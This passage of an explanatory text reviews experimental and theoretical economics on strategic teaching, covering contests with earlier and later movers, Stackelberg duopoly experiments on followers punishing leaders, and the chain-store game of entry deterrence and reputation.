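| Later mover | 59.3 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 39.8 |
| Simultaneous players | 33.6 | 38.4 | 43.8 | 28.2 |

In the single round, later movers earned about four times as much as earlier movers. Simultaneous players came close to the prediction, so the gap came from moving first and not simply from students misunderstanding the contest. An earlier mover can earn 36 by investing 36 if the later mover best responds, so earlier movers' earnings of 11 mean that many later movers did not best respond.

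In the single round, most of the 40 earlier movers invested very little and a smaller group invested a lot, so almost none were near the average of 29. Only three invested between 30 and 42. Hörtnagl and colleagues call any investment below 36 an attempt to collude, since both players earn more if both invest less. They count an attempt as successful if the later mover also invests less than 36.

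By this definition, 28 of the 40 earlier movers tried to collude in the single round, and 15 of them succeeded. On average, the 28 invested 8 and the later movers who saw those investments invested 49. The best response to 8 is about 26, so later movers could be expected to invest more than the earlier movers, but 18 of the 28 later movers invested more than the best response.

The averages that Hörtnagl and colleagues report imply that later movers' replies fell into two groups. In the 15 successful pairs, later movers invested 12 on average. The other 13 later movers faced investments averaging 11 and replied with about 93. They earned about 31 each, when best responses would have earned them at least 74. Each gave up more than 40 to cut roughly 20 from the earnings of an earlier mover who had shown restraint.

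Teaching does not explain these replies. The later movers had no reason to expect another round with the same person, and making low investments less rewarding would not teach earlier movers to invest little. Reciprocity does not explain them either, because a low investment is kind to the later mover. Inequality aversion also fails to explain them, since the best response already leaves the later mover ahead.

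Later movers also responded aggressively to high investments. Earlier movers who invested more than 36 averaged 86, and the later movers they faced averaged 79, although the best response to 86 is 25. The later movers lost 14 on average and would have lost nothing by staying out. Someone trying to teach an earlier mover to invest less would behave the same way, but these later movers had nobody to teach. Any estimate of teaching in a repeated contest has to subtract the aggression that people show in a single round.

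### Wanting to be ahead

Hörtnagl and colleagues explain the one-round results with a model in which players may care about being ahead. A player tries to maximize its own earnings minus α times its rival's earnings. If α is 0, the player is selfish, and if α is 1, it cares only about the difference between its earnings and its rival's.

Caring about the difference raises the best response. Each extra unit that the later mover invests now has two benefits, a larger share for itself and a smaller one for its rival. With y for its own investment, it stops adding units when 144(1 + α)x/(x + y)² = 1, which gives

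y = 12√((1 + α)x) − x.

Suppose the later mover has α = 1 and a selfish earlier mover knows it. If the earlier mover invests x, the two investments add up to 12√(2x), so the earlier mover earns 144x/(12√(2x)) − x, or 6√(2x) − x. This is largest at x = 18, to which the later mover replies with 54. Together they invest 72, as in the standard equilibrium, but the earlier mover gets a quarter of the prize instead of half.

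The table shows the equilibrium for other combinations, assuming that each player knows what the other cares about.

| Earlier mover's α | Later mover's α | Earlier mover invests | Later mover invests | Earlier mover earns | Later mover earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 54 | 18 | 54 |
| 1 | 0 | 81 | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

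A later mover who cares about being ahead earns more money than a selfish one, as long as the earlier mover is selfish and knows the later mover's preference. The earlier mover invests less because it expects the later mover to respond to any investment with a high one. This gives a selfish later mover a reason to pretend to care about being ahead.

The model fits the broad pattern in the single round. Some earlier movers invested little and ended up well behind, as selfish players would against rivals who care about being ahead. Others invested a lot and earned about as much as their rivals or slightly more, as players who care about being ahead would. Unlike reciprocity and inequality aversion, the model also allows later movers to respond to a low investment by investing more than the best response.

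Wanting to earn more than the other player does not explain how high some of those replies were. A later mover who cared only about the difference in earnings would reply to an investment of 11 with about 46, and would end up about 52 ahead. The 13 later movers who replied with about 93 ended up only about 22 ahead. Taken at face value, these averages imply an α above 5, meaning that they would give up one unit of their own earnings to take a fifth of a unit from someone else. It seems more likely that some were still learning how the contest worked, or enjoyed taking almost the whole prize.

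The earlier movers' expectations also fit the model poorly. Hörtnagl and colleagues asked each earlier mover what reply they expected. Of those who invested less than 36 in the single round, 71% expected the later mover to invest less than the best response. Most of them therefore seem to have hoped for cooperation, whereas in the model, earlier movers invest little because they expect an aggressive reply. Hörtnagl and colleagues say their data cannot settle the matter, because they asked only about the reply to the investment the earlier mover had actually chosen.

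### The same partner for twelve rounds

Most later movers no longer punished restraint when they had a fixed partner. The table compares the rounds in which the earlier mover invested less than 36.

| | One round | Twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier movers' investments below 36 | 70% | 56% |
| Earlier mover's average investment in those cases | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Later mover's average reply | 49.5 | 31.4 |
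| Earlier mover earned | 18.2 | 34.7 |
| Later mover earned | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| Share of those cases in which both invested less than 36 | 54% | 75% |

In most of these cases in the repeated part, the later mover invested less than the best response. The later mover still tended to take the larger share. When both players invested less than 36, the later mover invested more than the earlier mover 52% of the time, the same amount 44% of the time, and less 4% of the time.

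A selfish later mover can benefit from holding back like this. In the rounds in which both invested less than 36, the earlier mover averaged 8.5 and the later mover 11.4, investments at which the later mover earns 71 and the earlier mover 53. The best response to 8.5 is about 27, which would earn the later mover 82 but leave the earlier mover with 27. The earlier mover could then do better by going back to 36, and the later mover would earn only 36. So the later mover gives up 11 in the current round to avoid earning 35 less in each round in which the earlier mover invests 36.

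This is strategic teaching by reward, in which the later mover gives up payoff to show the earlier mover that investing little is worthwhile, and both gain. Hörtnagl and colleagues suggest instead that the pressure came from the earlier mover, who with a fixed partner can retaliate in the next round if the later mover takes too much. In that case the earlier mover is teaching the later mover to hold back. Both accounts involve looking ahead and are consistent with the averages.

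These results are also consistent with nobody looking ahead. The single round always came first, so in the repeated part later movers had more experience as well as a fixed partner. The 13 who had replied to low investments with about 93 may have noticed how much those replies cost them. Experience did not lower investment in general, since simultaneous players invested more in the repeated part than in the single round, but they chose without seeing the other's investment, which is a different task from choosing a reply. Replies in the last round would help tell these explanations apart, but Hörtnagl and colleagues' averages pool all 12 rounds.

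Earlier movers invested more with a fixed partner (36.6 on average) than in the single round (29.0), the opposite of what teaching by punishment would predict. The aggressive replies in the single round may have taught some of them that investing less would not help them. But simultaneous players raised their investments even more, from 33.6 to 43.8, so the replies may have had little to do with the increase.

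When earlier movers invested heavily in the repeated part, they usually anticipated the later mover's high reply. They invested 36 or more in 213 of the 480 rounds, and in 83% of those they expected a reply above the best response. On average they expected the later mover to invest 56, twice the best response of 28.

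## Quantity leaders and followers in duopoly experiments

Unlike in the two-player contests, where moving first should have given no advantage, when two firms choose how much to produce, the one that moves first should earn twice as much as the other. A later mover who teaches in such a market is trying to get the earlier mover to give up that advantage.

In a Stackelberg duopoly, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader commits to an output and the follower sees it before choosing its own. If both firms choose at once, the market is a Cournot duopoly. Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, compared the two in the laboratory, and later experimenters have reused their market.

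The price is 30 minus total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the leader produces qL and the follower qF, each firm makes 24 − qL − qF on every unit it sells. The follower therefore has 24 − qL to divide between its output and its profit per unit, and the product of the two is largest when they are equal. Its best response is

qF = 12 − qL/2.

The leader then also makes 12 − qL/2 on each unit, so it earns qL(12 − qL/2), which is largest when qL is 12. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the leader produces 12 and earns 72, while the follower produces 6 and earns 36. In the Cournot market, each firm produces 8 and earns 64. If each firm produces 6, they earn the highest joint profit, 72 each, but a follower that sees the leader produce 6 can earn 81 by producing 9.

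### What a lesson costs a follower

The table shows what happens when the leader produces 12 and the follower produces its best response of 6 or something higher.

| Follower's reply to 12 | Follower earns | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 72 |
| 7 | 35 | 60 |
| 8 | 32 | 48 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

A follower who matches the leader's 12 drives the price down to the cost of production. The follower gives up 36 and the leader loses 72. If the leader then drops to 8 and the follower best responds, the follower earns 64, which is 28 more than it would have earned by best responding to another 12. After two such rounds, the follower has more than recovered the 36 it gave up.

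A milder lesson costs the follower much less. A follower who produces d units more than its best response lowers its own profit by d² and the leader's by d × qL. If the leader produces 12, the first extra unit lowers the follower's profit by 1 and the leader's by 12. That one unit makes 12 less profitable for the leader than 8, if the follower answers 8 with 8.

A follower could also turn the Stackelberg market back into a Cournot market by producing 8 every time, whatever the leader does. The leader would then earn 63 from an output of 9, 60 from 10 and 48 from 12, so its best choice would be 8. As long as the leader produced between 4 and 12, the follower would never earn more than 4 less per round than it would from its best response.

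A follower in a Stackelberg market has to keep the leader believing that it will punish high output for as long as it wants the leader to produce less. Against a follower who best responds, the leader earns 72 by producing 12 and 64 by producing 8, so a leader who no longer expects punishment will go back to 12. In the contest, by contrast, an earlier mover who cut its investment from 64 to 36 gained a little even if the later mover never punished again.

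### Leaders and followers who meet once

In the random-matching version of the Stackelberg market, 22 leaders and 22 followers played ten rounds. Each pair met only once, so followers could not gain from teaching leaders.

Leaders produced 10.19 on average instead of the predicted 12, and followers produced 8.32, although the best response to 10.19 is about 6.9. Total output was 18.5, compared with 16.1 in the Cournot market with random matching. Moving in sequence therefore raised the total, as the theory predicts, whereas in the three-player contests it lowered the total.

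Lau and Leung, in *Estimating a Parsimonious Model of Inequality Aversion in Stackelberg Duopoly Experiments*, examined each choice in the same data. Followers chose their best response in 112 of the 220 rounds, produced more than that in 92, and produced less in 16. A straight line fitted to their choices is much flatter than the predicted line, which falls by half a unit for each additional unit the leader produces.

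Most of the followers' extra output came in reply to high leader outputs. In a companion paper, *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) report that the average reply was almost exactly the best response when the leader produced 7 or less, and more than a unit above it when the leader produced more. They add that leaders would have earned much more by producing less than 12.

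Some leaders seem to have noticed this. Over all rounds, 27% of leaders' choices were 12 and 17% were 8. In the ninth round, the shares were 14% and 23%. With 22 leaders, 14% is three people, so these figures are rough. Still, leaders appear to have moved away from the equilibrium output of 12 in a market where no follower could profit from teaching them.

### Aversion to earning less

Huck, Müller and Normann attribute the followers' behaviour to a dislike of earning less than the other player. Lau and Leung tested this idea with a simplified version of a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In the model, a player with inequality aversion tries to maximize

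own earnings − a × (amount behind) − b × (amount ahead).

Lau and Leung assume that a share p of followers have these preferences, all with the same a and b, and that the rest care only about their own earnings.

The gap between the two firms' earnings is their profit per unit multiplied by the difference in their outputs, so a follower can close it by matching the leader's output. If b is zero, an inequality-averse follower's output falls, rises and then falls again as the leader's output increases. For leader outputs up to 8, the follower maximizes its own profit because it earns at least as much as the leader. From 8 to 24(1 + a)/(3 + 2a), it matches the leader. Above that point, matching would reduce its own profit too much, so it compromises by producing 12 − qL/(2(1 + a)).

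Lau and Leung estimate that p is 0.39, a is 5.2 and b is 0.16, though b is not significantly different from zero. These estimates imply that about four in ten followers would match any leader output up to 11 and would respond to 12 with about 11. Responding with 11 earns the follower 11 and the leader 12. The best response to 12 would earn the follower 36, but the leader would earn 72. This model fits the data far better than one in which all followers are selfish.

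The records of which follower made which choice no longer exist, so Lau and Leung had to treat all 220 replies as independent. Their estimates therefore cannot show whether four in ten followers always matched or most followers matched some of the time.

The model has trouble explaining how followers respond to an output of 8. A follower who also produces 8 earns the most it can, and both firms earn the same, so selfish and inequality-averse followers should all choose 8. But in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2007) find that followers produced more than 8 in 11 of the 38 such cases in the same data. They explain this by reciprocity, estimating that followers begin to treat a leader as unkind at an output of about 5.7. A wish to be ahead would also explain it, since the first unit above 8 lowers the follower's earnings by 1 and the leader's by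 8.

Followers' past experience also matters. In *Reciprocal strategies and aspiration levels in a Cournot-Stackelberg experiment* (Huck and Wallace, 2002), followers wrote down a reply to every output the leader might choose. Their response schedules were rather flat. They punished leaders who tried to exploit moving first and cooperated with leaders who limited their output.

A follower with a flat schedule, who always produces 8 for example, takes away most of the leader's advantage while giving up little profit. But these followers played the Stackelberg market only once, so they had no later round in which to benefit from doing this. Followers who had first played a symmetric market were more aggressive, which Huck and Wallace take as a hint that people judge an outcome against what they have come to expect. A model that depends only on current-round payoffs cannot explain this effect.

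Cardella and Chiu (2012), in *Stackelberg in the lab*, tested whether followers' replies came from haste or passing anger. They made some followers wait ten minutes before replying and had some participants decide in pairs. Neither change had much effect on followers, who still did not maximize their profits. Leaders who decided in pairs did produce less than individual leaders, which was closer to the most profitable quantity given how followers replied.

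### Keeping the same partner

*Stackelberg beats Cournot* also includes markets in which the same two firms stayed together. These fixed pairs competed less intensely in both the Stackelberg and the Cournot market, although total output was still higher in the Stackelberg market. According to Huck and colleagues, the pairs colluded considerably when both firms chose at once and to some extent when one moved first.

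This is the direction we would expect if followers were teaching leaders. But collusion was stronger in the Cournot market, where neither firm can respond to the other within the round. Firms in either market can punish or reward each other in the next round, and that may be enough to lower output. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that followers taught leaders anything beyond what two firms choosing at the same time teach each other.

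Lau and Leung left the fixed pairs out of their estimates because their model assumes players meet only once. The model can still help show whether inequality aversion alone would produce the difference. A dislike of earning less than the partner does not depend on whether the partner will come back, so an inequality-averse follower should reply to a given output the same way in both cases, and only the leader's knowledge of the follower changes.

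In *Non-Stackelberg outcomes in Stackelberg duopoly experiments*, an earlier version of their work, Lau and Leung (2006) worked out when a leader who cannot tell the two kinds of follower apart should produce 8. At least a third of followers must be inequality-averse, and a must be at least 1/(8p − 1). Their estimates comfortably meet both conditions and imply that a leader can expect to earn about 49 by producing 12, 58 by producing 10 and 64 by producing 8.

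A leader with a fixed partner can learn whether its follower is selfish or inequality-averse. It should then produce 12 against a selfish follower, for a total output of 18, and 8 against an inequality-averse one, for a total of 16. With 39% of followers inequality-averse, total output would average about 17.2. A leader that knew only the proportions of each type would always produce 8, and the total would be 16. So if leaders understand the followers they face, the model predicts more output with fixed partners, but the experiment found less.

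Leaders with changing partners clearly did not understand their followers that well, since total output in those markets was 18.5. A total of 17.2 is lower than that, so inequality aversion could explain the direction of the difference if leaders learn about one partner faster than about a whole population, which seems plausible.

Inequity aversion has more trouble explaining the collusion. For both firms to settle on 6, the follower has to answer 6 with 6 instead of 9. If the follower raises its output slightly above 6, its earnings rise at a rate of 6 per unit and the leader's fall at the same rate, so the gap grows at a rate of 12. A follower who dislikes being ahead will therefore hold back only if b is at least 0.5, about three times the estimate.

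A follower who cares about later rounds has a better reason to hold back. Matching the leader's quantity of 6 lowers the follower's profit by 9 in that round, but if it keeps the leader from going back to 8, the follower earns 72 instead of 64 in each later round. This is teaching by reward, as in the contests with fixed partners. A reciprocal follower would also match the leader, but should reward restraint in a stranger too, and followers who met each leader only once usually did not.

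### When firms choose who leads

Huck and colleagues then let the firms decide who would lead. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired students at random within groups of ten, and each student could commit to an output straight away or wait. A student who waited while the other committed became the follower. If both waited, they chose at the same time.

Early outputs averaged 9.15, and students chose the leader's equilibrium output of 12 in only 10% of their early commitments. Followers produced more when the leader's output, qL, was higher (the fitted line is 6.98 + 0.154 × qL), whereas the best response falls by half a unit for each unit the leader adds. They were kinder than followers in the first experiment to leaders who produced little, and harsher to leaders who produced more than 9.

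Followers also became more reciprocal as the rounds went on, while the share of early commitments at 6 or 7 rose from 10% in the first half of the experiment to 24% in the second. A fixed taste for equal earnings would not by itself make followers harsher with experience. Learning that punishment works would make them harsher, but in a group of ten they met the same person only once every nine rounds on average, and that person might not lead the next time.

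Leaders may also hold back because they expect punishment, even if no follower has punished them yet. Kecinski's *Inequality Aversion Dominates Competitive Behavior in Dynamic Sequential Duopolies* studies a two-period duopoly in which a firm that gets ahead can spend its extra profit on lowering its costs. First movers should have earned much more than second movers, but the most common result was the Cournot outcome. Kecinski attributes this either to fear of punishment or to a preference for equal earnings.

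### Fifteen rounds and the last one

Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, ran the same market for either one round or fifteen, which helps to separate teaching from preferences. In some sessions each firm was one person, and in others it was a team of three who had to agree on an output in an electronic chat. In half the treatments, followers replied after seeing the leader's output. In the other half, they wrote down a reply to each of the leader's 13 possible outputs every round.

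All 324 students kept their roles, and the computer re-paired the firms every round within sets of three leaders and three followers, so a follower met the same leader in one round out of three on average. Answering a quantity of 12 with 12 would still cost the follower 36 in profit, but the expected gain from teaching the leader would drop to about 9 a round. The follower would then need four later rounds to recover the loss.

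The table shows average outputs. The fifteen-round figures leave out the first two rounds.

| | Leader, one round | Leader, fifteen rounds | Follower, one round | Follower, fifteen rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, replying to the output they saw | 9.11 | 10.37 | 8.11 | 7.77 |
| Teams, replying to the output they saw | 9.33 | 8.41 | 7.67 | 7.99 |
| Individuals, writing full schedules | 9.67 | 9.29 | 7.11 | 7.99 |
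| Teams, writing full schedules | 10.67 | 8.73 | 7.00 | 8.16 |

Leader teams produced less in the long game than in the one-round game, but individual leaders showed no consistent change. The one-round figures in each row come from only nine individuals or six teams, so small differences are weak evidence.

In the single round, followers' average schedules were close to the best response, though somewhat too high when the leader produced more than 8. In the long game, the average schedule fell until the leader's output reached 7, rose until it reached 11 or 12, and then fell again. Lau and Leung's model predicts this shape, but selfish followers would also produce it if they matched high outputs to discourage leaders from choosing them.

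Müller and Tan therefore compared the schedules that individual followers wrote in rounds 14 and 15. Someone who punishes in order to teach should stop in the last round. Two of the 18 followers clearly did this. In round 14 they gave their best response only to low outputs, and in round 15 they gave it to every output. Two others came close. Seven gave their best response all or nearly all of the time, and the remaining seven either kept rewarding and punishing to the end or followed no clear rule.

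Between two and four of the 18 followers look like strategic teachers. The group is small, but it is hard to see why a taste for fairness would disappear in exactly the last round.

Teams departed further from the best response than individuals did. Müller and Tan fit Lau and Leung's model to the long games in which followers saw the leader's output first, and estimate that 28% of individual followers and 77% of follower teams were inequality-averse. When followers wrote full schedules of responses instead, the figures were 28% and 42%. The students all came from the same university, and putting them into teams should not have changed their tastes so much. The estimated share of inequality-averse followers appears to include people who rewarded and punished for strategic reasons.

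Müller and Tan suggest that the length of the game affects which side wins a team's discussion. In a single round, strategic players have no reason to punish, so they side with the teammates who want the highest profit now. In a long game, they side with the teammates who like to reward and punish, and together they persuade the profit maximizers.

The chats contain some evidence of this. Müller and Tan read the 180 discussions held by the 12 follower teams in the long game and sorted the statements by motive. About 42% argued for the highest profit in the current round, 11% argued for influencing leaders, and 13% expressed a taste for rewarding or punishing. Another 25% argued against maximizing current profit, but the motive could have been either influence or taste.

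These teams talked about influencing leaders more often when discussing how to reward a low output, and their case for punishing a high output rested more on what the leader deserved. When the leader had produced 6 or 7, teams made 23 statements about influencing leaders and 16 that expressed a taste for rewarding or punishing. When the leader had produced 10 or more, they made 16 of the first kind and 30 of the second.

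## An incumbent that fights entrants: the chain-store game

In the duopoly experiments, a follower could gain from teaching a leader only if the two were likely to meet again. In the chain-store game, an incumbent firm faces a series of possible entrants once each, but it can still gain from teaching because later entrants see how it treated earlier ones. Each entrant moves first, and its investment is a yes-or-no choice of whether to enter the market. The incumbent can teach by fighting an entrant, for example with a price war that costs both of them money.

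Some firms do seem to fight newcomers. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, mention early twentieth-century government studies that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. They add that it is hard to tell whether the lines also wanted to discourage firms that had not yet entered.

### Selten's paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the game in *The chain store paradox* (1978). He imagined a chain with branches in twenty towns. In each town, one local business may open a competing shop, and the businesses decide one after another. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, wrote the payoffs for one town in a simple form, with a greater than 1 and b between 0 and 1.

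| What happens | Entrant earns | Incumbent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares the market | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Fighting lowers each firm's payoff by 1 compared with sharing. If a is 2, an incumbent that fights once and thereby keeps out one later entrant gives up 1 and gains 2. With nineteen more entrants to come, fighting the first one looks clearly worthwhile.

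Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. If the last entrant enters, the incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market. The last entrant knows this and enters, whatever the incumbent did before. Fighting the second-to-last entrant therefore cannot influence the last one, so the incumbent shares there too, and the second-to-last entrant enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, everyone enters and the incumbent never fights.

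Selten called this a paradox because the argument is correct but hard to believe. In a passage reproduced in *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013), he grants that only the induction is correct as game theory, but he finds deterrence "much more convincing" and says he would follow it as the incumbent. The induction also implies, as Milgrom and Roberts point out, that an entrant who has watched the incumbent fight every earlier entrant must still be certain that the incumbent will share the market next time.

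Selten thought the answer lay in how people actually make decisions. The working-paper version, *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), calls for a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player should assign probabilities to what the others will do later and choose the best response, without assuming that they follow an equilibrium. An incumbent who thinks entrants expect past behaviour to continue will fight, which is the simplest form of strategic teaching. The weakness, as Kreps and Wilson note, is that the theorist has to make up the probabilities.

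### A small chance that the incumbent likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson kept everyone fully rational and changed what the entrants know. In their model, entrants think there is a small probability that the incumbent is tough, meaning that it earns 0 by fighting and −1 by sharing. A tough incumbent fights every entrant. An incumbent that isn't tough is ordinary and has the payoffs in the table. Only the incumbent knows which it is. The incumbent's reputation, p, is the probability that entrants currently give to its being tough.

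Entrant numbers count down, so entrant 1 is the last and entrant 5 has four others after it. A firm that enters earns b if the incumbent shares and b − 1 if the incumbent fights, so its expected payoff is b minus the probability of a fight. It enters if that probability is below b.

An ordinary incumbent has no reason to fight entrant 1, so the probability of a fight is p. Entrant 1 enters if p is below b and stays out if p is above b.

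When entrant 2 enters, only entrant 1 is still to come. If an ordinary incumbent shares, it reveals that it is ordinary, because a tough incumbent never shares, and entrant 1 then enters. If it fights, it loses 1 now and gains a if entrant 1 stays out. When p is above b, the ordinary incumbent always fights. Since both kinds of incumbent fight, fighting doesn't change p, and entrant 1 stays out.

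When p is below b, the ordinary incumbent can neither always fight nor always share. If entrants expected it always to fight, a fight would leave p below b, so entrant 1 would still enter and the incumbent would lose 1 without deterring it. If they expected it always to share, a fight would convince entrant 1 that the incumbent was tough, so an ordinary incumbent would gain a − 1 by fighting. It must therefore fight with some probability f between 0 and 1.

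Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the entrants' belief after they see a fight:

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The denominator is the total probability of a fight, counting both kinds of incumbent. The ordinary incumbent is willing to randomise only if fighting and sharing are worth the same to it, which requires entrant 1 to be undecided too. That happens when the belief after a fight is exactly b. Setting the formula equal to b gives

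f = p(1 − b) / ((1 − p)b),

and the total probability of a fight becomes p/b. Entrant 1 then stays out with probability 1/a, so a fight brings the incumbent an expected gain of a × 1/a = 1, which just covers its cost.

Entrant 2 can work out that it faces a fight with probability p/b, so it enters if p/b is below b, that is, if p is below b².

The exponent on b rises by one for each earlier entrant. Entrant n stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it. An ordinary incumbent always fights entrant n if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it randomises so that a fight raises the entrants' belief to bⁿ⁻¹. If it ever shares the market, the belief drops to 0 and all later entrants enter. Since b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks as n grows, so when many entrants are still to come, even a tiny chance that the incumbent is tough keeps them out.

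### An example with a prior of 0.1

Suppose that b is 1/2 and that entrants start out believing there is a 10% chance that the incumbent is tough. The table shows what would happen if each entrant entered.

| Entrants left | Belief that the incumbent is tough | Ordinary incumbent fights with probability | Total probability of a fight | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Stays out |
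| 4 | 0.1 | 7/9 | 0.8 | Stays out |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.4 | Enters |
| 2, after one fight | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.5 | Undecided |
| 1, after two fights | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Undecided |

No one enters while four or more potential entrants remain. With four left, an ordinary incumbent might share the market, but the risk of a fight is still 80%, above the 50% at which entry breaks even. With three left, the risk falls to 40%, so the next one enters.

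An ordinary incumbent then shares two times out of three, after which the last two entrants both enter. If it fights, the belief rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and entrant 2 is indifferent between entering and staying out. If entrant 2 stays out, the incumbent has no chance to fight again, so the belief stays at 0.25. This is below the 0.5 needed to keep out entrant 1, who enters.

In Selten's version with twenty towns and a = 2, an ordinary incumbent expects to earn 34 in this equilibrium, 2 from each of the first seventeen towns and a total of 0 from the last three. Without the 10% doubt, it would earn 0.

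In a long game, the probability that entrants assign to the incumbent being tough hardly matters. If they put it at one in a thousand, they stay out as long as at least ten of them remain. Halving it lengthens the final stretch in which someone may enter by about one entrant.

The first seventeen entrants stay out without having seen a fight. If one of the first sixteen entered by mistake, the incumbent would fight, and the other entrants would still put the chance that the incumbent is tough at 0.1, because they expected either kind of incumbent to fight. Fighting early therefore keeps the incumbent's reputation from falling but does not improve it. The earlier movers in this model work out beforehand that entering would leave them worse off, whereas a taught player would learn this from experience.

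An ordinary incumbent fights in the early towns because sharing once would destroy its reputation for fighting. Kreps and Wilson accept the criticism that reputation is fragile in their model, but reply that this fragility seems to be what makes it powerful. The incumbent must also care enough about future rounds. If its discount factor per round is below 1/(a + 1), which is 1/3 when a is 2, it shares at the first entry.

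Other equilibria exist, but they look odd. In one, entrants who see a fight think the incumbent is less likely to be tough. Kreps and Wilson rule out beliefs like that and show that play must then follow the path above, except at borderline values of the prior.

### How little doubt is enough

Milgrom and Roberts found nearly the same pattern by giving entrants a different doubt about the incumbent. Fighting always costs their incumbent money, but entrants think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. Economists call such a player a commitment type, and an ordinary incumbent gains by imitating it. Because ordinary incumbents differ in how much fighting costs them, and entrants differ in what they can earn elsewhere, nobody needs to randomise. Each ordinary incumbent fights up to some point in the series, and those with lower costs keep fighting for longer.

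Milgrom and Roberts also calculated how many entrants would test an incumbent that always fights. Suppose that unopposed entry earns 1, a fight leaves the entrant with 0, and every entrant can earn at least 0.75 by staying out. A firm enters only if it puts the risk of a fight at 25% or less, so by Bayes' rule each fight multiplies the probability that entrants assign to the incumbent always fighting by at least four. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, it passes one in four after at most four fights, and nobody enters again. If it starts at one in a billion, entry stops after at most fourteen fights, however long the series.

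The doubt does not have to be about the incumbent. Milgrom and Roberts describe an incumbent facing two entrants in one of three equally likely situations. The incumbent always fights in the first and would rather share in the other two.

- The first entrant always knows the situation.
- The second entrant recognises the third situation but cannot tell the first from the second.
- The incumbent cannot tell the second from the third.

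In the third situation, all three firms know that the incumbent would rather share, but the incumbent does not know that the second entrant knows this. Fighting the first entrant lowers the incumbent's payoff by 0.2 and has an even chance of keeping out the second, which is worth 1. The incumbent would therefore fight, so the first entrant stays out. Selten's induction fails because it needs common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the incumbent's payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end.

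Entrants can have reputations too. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single entrant that can enter repeatedly and may itself be tough, meaning that it would rather enter and face a fight than stay out. Ordinary firms on both sides then have a reason to bluff. Each round of fighting costs both firms, and each hopes the other will give way first. In a continuous-time version with a = 2 and b = 1/2, if each side initially puts the chance that the other is tough at 0.1, the entrant gives way at the very start with a probability of 68%. Otherwise, the fight goes on until one side gives way or each is sure the other is tough. The incumbent has the advantage because winning is worth more to it relative to the cost of fighting.

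Outside information can weaken deterrence. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) add a signal about the incumbent's type that everyone sees at the end of each round. If the incumbent is ordinary, the signals tend to expose it over time, eroding any reputation it gains by fighting. When the cost of fighting is below a critical level, a long enough series still keeps out all the early entrants. Above that level, some entry continues however long the series and however patient the incumbent. Selten's result holds when the signals are very informative, and Kreps and Wilson's holds when they are nearly uninformative.

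### Entrants and incumbents in the laboratory

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), one subject played the incumbent against a series of different entrants over eight periods. Some incumbents were strong and earned more by fighting in any period, while the rest were weak and earned more in the current period by sharing. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reused these payoffs and reports that a weak incumbent earned 160 by sharing and 70 by fighting, so each fight reduced its earnings in that period by 90.

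Weak incumbents often fought all the entrants they met in the early periods. This fits the reputation model better than it fits Selten's induction. But Jung and colleagues also found high levels of early fighting when they planted no strong incumbents. If all players believed that the stated payoffs fully described everyone's incentives, Selten's argument would apply to that version and nobody would fight. They also rejected several specific predictions of Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium and found important departures from more general versions of it.

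An incumbent that fights the first few entrants may be teaching later ones to stay out, or it may resent losing its monopoly. The length of the series should help distinguish these motives, because teaching is more useful when more entrants remain, whereas resentment should not depend on how many remain. Tingley and Walter ran the game with four entrants in some sessions and eight in others, using subjects from Princeton University's laboratory. They told entrants that each incumbent had a one-in-three chance of being committed to fighting. Incumbents chose whether to fight before learning whether the entrant had come in, so the experimenters also recorded what incumbents would have done against entrants who stayed out.

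In equilibrium with eight entrants, ordinary incumbents fight early on and entrants stay out. With four, ordinary incumbents should give way much more often to the first three entrants, and entrants should come in early. In the experiment, incumbents facing four entrants were just as likely to fight early on as those facing eight.

This counts against the idea that subjects worked out the value of a reputation. It counts less against a looser kind of teaching, in which an incumbent sees that some entrants are still to come and fights without counting them. Subjects also fought more as they gained experience with the game, as they would if they were learning that fighting keeps others out. A simple dislike of entrants would not explain that increase.

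Building a reputation did benefit the incumbent. Entrants who had seen it back down were significantly more likely to challenge it than entrants who had not. But the second group includes both entrants who had seen a fight and entrants who had seen neither response, so the comparison is stronger evidence that backing down invites entry than that fighting prevents it.

Later experiments gave the incumbent other ways to discourage entry, such as making threats that had no direct effect on payoffs. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) found that these threats deterred opponents in early periods and that incumbents became more eager to fight after making them. In the equilibrium, such threats should have no effect, since an ordinary incumbent would make them as readily as a tough one. One possible reason they worked is that people dislike going back on their word, which would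 give incumbents an incentive to carry out their threats.

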